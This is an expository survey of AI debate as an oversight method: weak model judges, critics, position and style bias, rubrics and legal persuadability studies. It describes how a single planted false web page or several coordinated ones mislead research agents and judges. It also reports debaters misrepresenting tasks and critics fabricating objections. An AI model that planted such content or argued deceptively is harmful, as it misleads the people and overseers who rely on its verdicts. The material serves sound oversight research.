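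The rule that required a search only after disagreement did worst overall, because all three jurors sometimes agreed on a wrong answer in the first round, and the discussion ended without anyone having to look for evidence. Using three different models as jurors didn't help, because they misled one another more often.

### When the source is wrong

All these systems depend on the documents being mostly true. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, points out that someone can mislead an AI agent by putting false information on a web page, without hiding any instructions in it. Defences that look for hidden commands won't detect this.

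*DRNOISE* (2026) measures how much damage one such page can do. Each of its 100 tasks requires a research agent to piece together an answer from ordinary records. In one task, the agent must identify the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered every March shipment on time. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components, but no document states the answer outright. The experimenters then added a short trade review that named a different company and changed nothing else.

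With the false document added, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents often found true records and still accepted the false summary without checking it against them. Telling the agents to verify their answers helped only partly.

The researchers separate finding a refutation from using it. Let $r$ be the chance that an agent finds evidence against the false answer before it stops searching. If $\delta_0$ is the chance that it gives the false answer without that evidence and $\delta_1$ the chance that it does so with it, the overall chance is

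$$d=(1-r)\,\delta_0+r\,\delta_1.$$

If $r=0.5$, $\delta_0=1$ and $\delta_1=0.2$, the agent gives the false answer 60% of the time. Even an agent that never ignores a refutation ($\delta_1=0$) can do badly if it stops too soon, and allowing it more searches won't help if it stops before using them. Suppose finding the refutation takes $m$ more searches, and before each one the agent stops with probability $s$ and accepts the false answer. The probability that it is wrong is then $1-(1-s)^m$, which is 59% for four searches and a 20% chance of stopping before each.

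A debate might help here, because the opponent has a reason to keep searching after the judge would have stopped. *DRNOISE* didn't test this, since its agents worked without opponents. The closest evidence comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which gave each retrieved document to a separate agent. The agents answered from their own documents and discussed their answers for up to three rounds, and another model then combined them. On questions with contradictory documents and one correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.1% with this method and 27.3% when it read all the documents together. GPT-4o-mini scored 38.5% and 21.0%. With no documents it scored 31.0%, so reading them all together had made it worse.

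When Wang and colleagues increased the number of false documents to three, their method also lost accuracy, though it remained more accurate than the alternatives. The method gives each document its own agent, so three false documents get three agents arguing for them. Anyone who can publish one false document can usually publish several, and a judge that counts sources will then accept the false claim.

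Tool-MAD's stability score wouldn't reveal the forgery either. A debater that accurately repeats a false page gets a perfect score for faithfulness, and the judge's instructions describe a higher score as a sign of reliability. Schlichtkrull recommends that agents look for corroboration elsewhere and assess how trustworthy each source is, as human fact-checkers do. That requires the judge to find out where a page got its information, and whether two pages that agree got it from the same source.

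Sources that were correct when written can also conflict. Tool-MAD's web search, used to check a claim about the police chief of Fort Myers, found that the chief had recently died, which suggested that the claim was false. The benchmark still listed the claim as true because its label was older. A judge that always trusted the most recent source would be right about Nigeria's cities, but the benchmark would mark it wrong about Fort Myers. To answer both correctly, the judge has to know what date each question refers to.

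## Checking a claim or taking it on trust

For many tasks, the judge can see everything it needs, such as a program and the problem it should solve, or every step of a logical argument, but may still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Debate helps with these tasks only if the judge uses the arguments to check the answer, because there is no hidden text for the debaters to reveal, unlike in QuALITY.

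### Nine tasks with and without a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind, compared the two situations. In three of its nine tasks, only the debaters could read the article in question. Five others hid nothing from the judge and covered general knowledge, arithmetic, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth used images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each task, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. All four models are now long outdated.

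Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but it did not always beat a judge that answered alone. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than alone. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 did better with a debate ($p=0.037$). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Later results for single judges without a hidden text, including those of Carro and colleagues, are also mixed.

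The researchers offer several reasons. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. The researchers also suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Asking judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict didn't help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because they relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments.

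The researchers also read 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this.

In another comparison, the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct 84% of the time on the five text tasks. Without an opponent, the model convinced the judge about as easily when that answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led the judge to reject many more of the wrong answers and a few more of the right ones.

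### A proposer and a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, took this freedom further. In their proposer-critic debates, neither side has to defend an answer that it rejected at the start:

1. The proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. The critic reads the solution and declares that it agrees or disagrees.
3. Both give two speeches, writing simultaneously in each round, and neither may switch position.
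4. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the whole exchange, and labels the solution correct or incorrect.

They compared this with three shorter formats, in which the judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), or the solution with only the critic's opening statement.

The problems came from a set of 976 programming-contest problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

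Most of the proposed solutions were correct, so a judge could score well on accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct solutions and how well it handles wrong ones. For each of these two classes,

$$F_1=\frac{2h}{2h+m},$$

where $h$ is the number of solutions in that class that the judge labelled correctly, and $m$ is the total number of mistakes in both classes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two $F_1$ scores.

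The table applies this to 1,000 programs written by Qwen3.5-122B, of which 737 are correct. The last two columns follow from the error rates of its judge, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B.

| | Judge that accepts everything | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted, of 737 | 737 | 702 | 703 |
| Wrong programs rejected, of 263 | 0 | 103 | 176 |
| Mistakes | 263 | 195 | 121 |
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
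| $F_1$ for correct programs | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| $F_1$ for wrong programs | 0 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| **Macro-F1** | **0.42** | **0.70** | **0.83** |

In the debate column, for example, the score for wrong programs is $2\times176/(2\times176+121)=0.74$. The judge that accepts everything has respectable-looking accuracy, but its macro-F1 is only 0.42.

### Three gains and two null results

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of stronger debaters with a weaker judge. In the next table, the critic's lead, calculated from the published error rates, is its macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge reads only the solution. Leads and gains are in points, where 100 points equal a full score of 1.

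| Task | Debaters | Judge | Critic's lead | Gain of debate over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 19 | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −6 | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
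| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1 | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Debate helped on three of the five pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two. The first gain depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions it was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. Using that estimate, the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. On the three pairings that improved, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. This matters if the verdicts are used as rewards in training, because accepting a wrong solution then rewards the model for flawed work.

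On the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected 21.0% of all solutions and wrongly accepted 16.0% when it saw only the solution. Adding the proposer's defence cut false rejections to 2.5% but raised false acceptances to 27.7%, so the defence made the judge more likely to accept solutions whether or not they were correct, much as explanations did for Cai and colleagues' judges of images. Adding a critic as well cut false rejections further, to 0.8%, and removed most of the extra false acceptances, bringing them down to 18.5%.

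More text from the proposer's side did not have this effect. Having two consultants each defend their own solution, instead of just one, left the judge's performance about the same for the larger Qwen models and lowered it for the smaller ones.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable either. On the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether it saw the full debate or only the critic's opening statement. A single critique also costs less, at about 2 cents per problem for the larger Qwen models, compared with 6 cents for the full debate. These results are for judging finished answers, and rebuttals might still be useful in training.

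### Claims to verify and testimony to summarise

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps under two conditions. The first is that the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The table fits this, since the critic's lead over the judge was large in the three pairings that gained from debate and absent in the other two. The gains can't be explained by models being better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true of all the debating models, including the ones whose debates didn't help.

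A judge that can find most of the errors itself has less to learn from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the debaters' own model, macro-F1 on the solution alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but macro-F1 after a debate rose only from 0.83 to 0.84. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The second condition is that the judge must verify the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony. Suppose a critic says that a program crashes when the input is an empty list, and the proposer denies it. If the judge just reports the disagreement and decides whom to believe, the more confident speaker may win. To be independent in the strict sense, the judge must go through the program line by line with an empty list and see what happens.

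To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' verdicts and fill in a questionnaire about each one. The questionnaire recorded, for instance, whether the judge had worked something out for itself or had only repeated what a participant said. They sampled about 20 programming verdicts of each kind (correct acceptances, false acceptances, correct rejections and false rejections) and included all the puzzle verdicts.

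| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The figures give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking. The last two judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, as if the critic had done the checking for them. Each figure for programming has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points, and no person checked Claude's classifications, so small differences mean little. The fall from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

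The example transcripts in Elasky and colleagues' paper fit their account less well than the statistics do. In one, the task was to build a tree of $n$ nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to $s$. The smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, but the program rejected only sums below $n$. A judge that saw only the program worked through the sample inputs and accepted it. After a debate, the judge tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, found that the program printed a tree with a sum of 5, and rejected it. Elasky and colleagues attribute the rejection to the critic's objection, but in the full transcript the critic agreed that the program was correct. The critic also endorsed the wrong answer in their example of a success on the puzzles. In both debates, neither debater disputed the solution, and the judge was right because it checked for itself.

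The example of a failure has a similar problem. The task was to count how many grid points someone must block to seal off a disc of radius $n$, and the program rounded $n$ up to a power of two and multiplied by four. This gives the right answer for the three sample inputs, 1, 2 and 3. For a radius of 4, the program prints 16, but the answer is 20. The critic disagreed with the program, but attacked code the proposer had not written. The gpt-oss judge noticed this and dismissed the objection. According to the paper, the judge also invented a special case for a radius of zero, but the program in the transcript does contain that case. The judge's real mistake was to take the proposer's formula on trust. Its table of "expected" outputs included a radius of 10, for which the problem statement gives no answer, so the judge used the formula's result.

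Critics also made up objections to correct solutions, in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming debates but less than 2% of puzzle debates. In one case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updates a counter, and reported the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge that reads code without running it can easily believe such a trace, whereas anyone can check an invented puzzle rule against several worked examples.

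### Opponents who have to disagree

A critic that is allowed to agree doesn't have to invent objections. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested what happens when debaters must take opposite sides. Their models could see the whole task and looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. They scored the results with $F_2$, a variant of $F_1$ that penalises missed mistakes more heavily than false alarms.

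GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 out of 100 on its own. When it debated Llama 3.1 70B, with both trying to win and another copy of GPT-4o-mini judging, the score fell to 62.1. The debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. When the same two models tried to reach agreement instead, they scored 82.1. The best result, 83.5, came from a collaborative format in which each debater supplied evidence the other had missed, conceded good points, looked for weaknesses in its own claims and supported those claims with verified quotations.

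Chen and colleagues explain the failure with the log-odds rule that Kovařík and Carey use. If debaters say whatever wins, they may send the same message whether the answer is right or wrong, and such a message shouldn't change the judge's estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that competition always leaves this outcome possible, so the wish to win alone can't guarantee an informative debate. They accept that some competitive debates, such as Khan and colleagues', are informative. Their proof that collaboration does at least as well assumes that collaborators want to inform the judge, and a prompt can't ensure that they do.

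The experiment provides little evidence about weak judges, since the judge was the same model as one of the debaters. It suggests that forcing models to disagree hurts performance when the judge can't easily expose a false objection. Skipping the debate whenever the two models already agreed raised the competitive score, but not to the level of the collaborative score.

### Asking the judge for a decisive test

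The obvious way to stop a judge from taking claims on trust is to tell it not to. In their main programming experiments, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge four instructions of this kind. It had to trace the program through at least one example, treat the proposer's defence as possibly biased, show an input that produced a wrong output before rejecting the program, and lean towards acceptance if in doubt. They then removed all four instructions and had the judges read the same transcripts again.

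| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B, with → without the safeguards | gpt-oss-20B, with → without the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
| Consultancy | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Critic's opening only | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.71 |
| Full debate | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.79 → 0.73 |

For the Qwen judge, the safeguards had lowered macro-F1 when there was no critic and made little difference when there was one. So part of the original 14-point advantage of debate came from instructions that hurt performance in consultancy. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the safeguards in every format, though the change in consultancy could be chance. Some of its decline was due to formatting, because without the safeguards the program couldn't read 13% of its debate verdicts.

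Elasky and colleagues removed the safeguards because they had seen the Qwen judge invent failing inputs. In one debate, both debaters correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected it. The judge had to give a counterexample to do so, and it falsely claimed that the program would overwrite the last item of a list whenever a certain variable was −1. The program checks for that case in the line just before. A judge that could run the program would have found the error at once.

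For future work, Elasky and colleagues propose a different instruction that asks the judge to name the strongest check that would distinguish the proposer's account from the critic's. For the disc problem, the judge could suggest counting the points for a radius that isn't among the samples. The judge might also compare the two accounts explicitly before deciding. The researchers tested neither idea.

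A judge may write down the relevant points and still not use them. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with the list in front of them. In most cases where a judge ruled for one side although the evidence was mixed and a neutral verdict was available, it had listed evidence against its own ruling. The share was lower for two open-weight judges, at 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. An instruction to name a decisive test could fail in the same way if the judge names the test but then doesn't carry it out or ignores the result.

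### An audit before deployment

Because debate helped some pairings and not others, Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before relying on debate. The developer takes a small sample of the real task with known answers, measures how accurately the critic and the judge each classify the solutions on their own, and reads some verdicts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, or the judge summarises without checking, further rounds of debate are unlikely to help.

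The two conditions may not be the right ones, since the evidence for them comes from five pairings. Three of the five gained from debate, so a measure unrelated to the benefit would still rank those three on top one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues considered more than one measure, which makes a chance match more likely. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so it isn't clear what would happen with a good critic and a judge that doesn't check, or with a poor critic and a judge that does. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was worse than the judge, and a judge that trusted it more would probably have made more mistakes. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could explain the gains instead. Debate may still have had a small effect in the two pairings with null results, since the experiment could reliably detect only gains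 of more than about 3 to 5 points. Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis that fits their experiments.

The audit also needs a reliable answer key. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs that the benchmark labelled wrong after a debate, but only 30% when they saw the program alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark itself. AI models reviewing it flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test was written to expect nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge accepted them, and its verdict counted as a mistake. A trustworthy key would be much harder to obtain for research proposals or long-term plans, the kind of work Elasky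 and colleagues ultimately want debate to assess.

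## Keeping tone, length and speaking order away from the judge

A judge that checks claims for itself can still favour the side that writes more, speaks last or lays out its points more neatly. Experimenters can limit these influences by changing what the judge reads or how it reaches a verdict. In the earlier model of a verdict, these measures can shrink the presentation term $s$, but they can't strengthen a weak $e$ because they give the judge no new evidence.

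### Word limits

In Khan and colleagues' early experiments, debaters won more often after revising their arguments in response to a critic. The revised arguments were much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether better reasoning or extra length had convinced the judge. They then ran a tournament on 291 QuALITY questions in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. Elo ratings rose with word count. Longer arguments can hold more evidence, so they may have deserved some of this rise, but the researchers also saw judges prefer longer arguments that were worse.

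Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested, so Khan and colleagues also filtered drafts by length. They asked for 100 words, generated three drafts for each argument they needed, and discarded any with fewer than 70 or more than 150 words. If too few drafts remained, they shortened an overlong one and marked the cut. Consultants were allowed twice as many words, so that three rounds came to at most 900 words in either format.

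One debater can still write twice as much as the other within these limits. A word limit also doesn't restrict tone or the number of claims. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had a word limit but were told to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric". Word limits hurt whichever side needs more room, often the one that has to supply missing context. When Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their human judges, nine said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and six said length made no difference.

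### Judging twice with the sides swapped

Suppose a judge favors whichever side it reads first, and this bias adds $b$ to that side's log-odds. If the judge's log-odds for answer A would be $e$ without the bias, they are $e+b$ when A comes first and $e-b$ when B does. If $e=0.3$ and $b=0.5$, the judge gives A a 69% chance in the first order and a 45% chance in the second, so the verdict changes. Averaging the two log-odds recovers $e$, as long as the bias is equally strong in both orders.

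Khan and colleagues had model judges read every debate in both orders for this reason. In their tests on 47 questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most sensitive to order, while GPT-4-Turbo and people were much less sensitive. They expected GPT-4-Turbo to be unsure when swapping the answers changed its verdict. It was less confident on average in these cases, but in 25% of them it was still more than 98% sure. A judge's stated confidence therefore can't replace a second reading with the answers swapped.

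The usual rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to accept a verdict only if it stays the same in both orders and to record a tie otherwise. This means judging each case twice, and it can leave many cases undecided. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest rate of the four, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest. The usual rule would record all of these comparisons as ties.

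*Judging the Judges* (2026), by contrast, found almost no position bias in five models. The tasks differed, and the result also depends on how bias is measured. A judge that favors the first answer in some cases and the second in others can show almost no bias on average, even though many of its verdicts depend on the order.

### Writing at the same time

Swapping the sides in a finished transcript can't undo the full effect of speaking order, because the debater that spoke second had already read the opposing speech and could answer it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that the second speaker had an advantage when debaters took turns.

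Khan and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write each round simultaneously, after reading only the earlier rounds. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used the same arrangement for debates on public policy. Neither side gets the last word, but neither can answer the other's final round, so a debater can save a false claim for the end and the judge will never read a rebuttal.

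If speakers have to take turns, an experimenter can rerun the whole debate in the opposite order. *When Order Matters* (2026) does this for discussions among several models, keeping the models, questions and rules the same. This requires a second debate rather than just a second reading, but it captures the effect of order on both what the debaters write and how the judge reads it.

### Hidden identities and plain formatting

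A judge may also favour a debater because of the debater's identity. Giovannelli and Kent's system, from May 2026, hides each debater's worldview from the adjudicator to prevent this. The adjudicator can't mark down an argument just for being labelled "Supernaturalist", but it can often guess the worldview from the argument itself. Similarly, a judge that tends to prefer text it wrote could often recognise that text without a label.

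*Beyond the Surface* (2025) shows how much style can contribute to self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote pairs of answers by different models in one shared style. The paper's measure of self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B with an "attractive" style, and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B with a humorous one. Removing the models' names would not have removed these differences in style. Khan and colleagues avoided self-preference in their main experiments because copies of a single model argued both sides. Anonymity also has a drawback, since a judge might reasonably want to know that one debater has often invented evidence.

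Formatting is easier to remove, because a simple program can strip it from both sides' arguments without changing a word. In *Judging the Judges*, formatting affected the models' choices much more than length or position did. Four of the five models chose text with headings, bold type and lists over plain prose with the same content in 73% to 97% of 30 pairs. Two human readers did so 57% of the time on average.

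### Telling the judge to ignore style

A simpler method is to instruct the judge to disregard style. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tells its judge to "Ignore persuasive language". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling judges not to let order influence them and to penalise unnecessary length. However, the style remains in the text, and the judge has to notice it before discounting it. Most of the people in Liu and colleagues' detective debates could not tell which side the experimenters had manipulated, and Khan and colleagues' judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions to distrust them.

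Other lines in the same judge's instructions are easier to apply than "ignore persuasive language" because they specify what to look for, not just what to disregard. The verdict must depend only on whether the first debater's original solution to a mathematics problem is correct, so a brilliant defence of a wrong solution should not help. If the solution relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, the judge must mark it wrong, because the debater may have made the theorem up.

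Giving the judge worked examples may also help. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in online debates by strength, after removing the labels showing which arguments supported or attacked others. Their rankings depended partly on length and position, and giving them worked examples with written reasoning reduced both effects.

A judge probably loses little by discounting a confident tone. Prasad and Nguyen asked ten models to estimate their own chances of winning during 60 debates. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the closing ones, and in 62% of debates both sides ended at 75% or higher. Even models that were told they were debating a copy of themselves and had exactly a 50% chance of winning raised their estimate to 57%. These estimates were private, but they suggest that a debater may sound as sure of a bad case as of a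 good one.

### Rubrics that score evidence

A rubric replaces the judge's overall impression with scores on fixed criteria. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, judges considered five things, including whether each side quoted the claim it was answering, how specific and verifiable its evidence was, and which arguments it had left unanswered. Considering unanswered arguments can help a debater that makes more claims than its opponent has room to answer.

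In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) used the scores to choose an answer. Several small models proposed answers, and GPT-5-mini gave each argument 0 to 5 points for factual grounding, logical structure, evidence quality, clarity of reasoning, relevance and sufficiency of its premises, handling of counterarguments and specificity. The answer with the highest average score led the round. If the same answer led after two rounds, it won. Otherwise, the models voted.

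Suppose a true answer and a false one receive these invented scores:

| Criterion | True answer, plainly argued | False answer, skilfully argued |
|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 5 | 1 |
| Evidence quality | 4 | 3 |
| The other six criteria together | 24 | 30 |
| **Total out of 40** | **33** | **34** |

The false answer wins even though the judge noticed that it was poorly grounded, because only 10 of the 40 points are for facts and evidence. In practice, the judge may not notice, because a debater that cites "a 2019 trial with 4,000 patients" looks well supported whether or not the trial exists. Unless the judge can look up the trial, a high score for evidence quality means only that the argument appears to have good evidence.

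Bilgin and colleagues' judge improved the smaller models' accuracy on some general-knowledge tests, but the gains depended on the models and the number of debaters. The judge, GPT-5-mini, was also much stronger than the models it was judging, so it may have already known many of the answers. The experiment therefore can't show that scoring the evidence caused the gains.

Other rubrics measure the quality of the discussion and aren't presented as measures of truth. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) scores "evidence independence", which, despite its name, measures whether a debater gives reasons for keeping or changing its position or just follows the majority. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, score "evidence grounding", along with how well an argument is justified and how well it follows instructions. They treat whether such scores predict correct answers as an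 open question. Their first results, on essay marking, compare the scores only with the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

A rubric would be more useful if its evidence score depended on a check of the evidence. In the story of Ines, the judge could withhold points for a quotation until a program had found it in the text.

### Ruling on one exchange at a time

Giovannelli and Kent's adjudicator rules on each challenge together with the reply to it, instead of giving one verdict on the whole debate. This prevents a stirring final speech from making up for an argument that failed earlier, and makes an evasive reply harder to miss. But style can still influence each ruling, and the adjudicator has to make many more rulings, which someone then has to combine.

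The way the system combines them can bring back an advantage for saying more. Each debater keeps a list of claims, gives each one a strength between 0 and 1, and revises them as the debate goes on. No claim may be stronger than the weakest thing it rests on. With the default settings, a position with $n$ claims of average strength $\bar s$ has an overall strength of

$$s_\theta=\bar s\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

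Giovannelli and Kent chose the formula to reward broader positions, but it can rank four middling claims above one that is nearly certain. Four claims of strength 0.6 give a position a strength of 0.48, while a single claim of strength 0.9 gives it 0.45.

A judge that rules on each piece of evidence separately can also miss how the pieces support one another. A second plate of food, a missing blanket and a cough in the hold may each have an innocent explanation, so the judge might dismiss all three, even though together they are strong evidence of a stowaway.

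### Stronger and weaker advocates before the same judge

Lawyers have long faced the problem of the better advocate winning. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis point out that a fair judge must be open to persuasion, since a hearing is pointless if the judge has already decided. But a judge who always sides with the better speaker isn't exercising judgment either. They describe the ideal judge as persuadable, but not unduly so.

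They tested model judges on 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about it. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case. Twenty model judges, some the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument from each side. The two arguments always came from different models and appeared in random order.

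Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so the merits of the cases should not favour any of them. If two advocates win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}.$$

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, $p_2$ is $50/200=0.25$. $p_2$ is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins, so adding 0.5 gives the better advocate's win rate.

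Averaged over all pairs, the better advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The gap was usually widest between GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, and GPT-4o, the weakest. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Better advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after hearing only the opposing side |
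|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(Gemini's first figure is for version 3 and the other two are for version 3.1.)

The other columns suggest that GPT-5-nano could hardly distinguish between the arguments, even though it has the lowest persuadability in the first column. It changed 58% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, whereas tossing a coin would change half. A test for an average lean would have missed this problem, because the model still chose the first party 51% of the time. When it was shown only the side it had originally ruled against, it usually switched to that side. Gemini and GPT-5.1 also had fairly low persuadability but rarely switched, which suggests that their verdicts reflected their own assessment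 of the case.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that order affected verdicts beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. This is clear for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual verdict 97% of the time when given no arguments. At that rate, two runs should disagree at most about 6% of the time, well below the 18% in the table. Gemini gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time, and its 11% may be entirely noise.

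### Legal content and rhetorical form

An advocate can win by raising a point the opponent missed, which gives the judge something new, or by putting the same points more convincingly. To separate these two effects, Suttle and Lillis included a summary of the arguments from the real case in half of the advocates' instructions. If better advocates win because they think of better points, giving everyone the points should narrow the gap between better and weaker advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

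They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy receiving the summary. Four judges heard the arguments from both models, and the copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates between 51% and 68%. Legal content therefore seems to matter somewhat, though the evidence is a little weaker than eight out of eight suggests because all four judges ruled on the same two models' work. GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, as we would expect if GPT-4o had been missing good points.

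Their third piece of evidence is that persuadability was lower for Irish cases than for American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. They reason that models have learned more American law, so the models are better at recognising strong legal arguments in American cases. But there were only five cases from each country, and the variation between countries was significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons, so the cases themselves may explain the difference.

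None of these tests changed the style of an argument while keeping its content fixed, and Suttle and Lillis say they can't measure how much style and content each contributed. The advantage that remained after everyone received the real arguments may come from style, but it may also come from choosing the best of those arguments and applying them well to the facts. Since the cases have no agreed answer, the experiment can't show whether the judges were right to be persuaded.

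Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments. Both agreed with the model judges that GPT-5.1 was best, but neither agreed that GPT-4o was worst. The model judges were probably responding in part to features that lawyers consider unimportant. The number of arguments may have influenced them, though not all in the same way. All four versions of the Qwen judges favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

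### Rewriting both sides in neutral prose

The most thorough way to remove style would be to have another model rewrite both sides' arguments before the judge reads them. In the story of Ines, one debater might write, "Any fool can see what a second plate means: there is a second mouth in that hold!" The other model might keep the evidence but drop the scorn, writing, "Ines carried a second plate below deck, which suggests that someone was there."

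Rewriting has risks that a word limit doesn't. The rewriter may drop a step, change the meaning or make a muddled argument look better than it was. It must leave verified quotations unchanged. It should also keep honest expressions of doubt, such as "probably", because they show the judge how confident the debater is.

No published experiment appears to have rewritten both sides of an AI debate in neutral prose and measured whether the judge became more accurate. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side, to make it more misleading. *Beyond the Surface* reduced a bias through rewriting, but it used styles that were far from neutral and worked with pairs of answers rather than debates.

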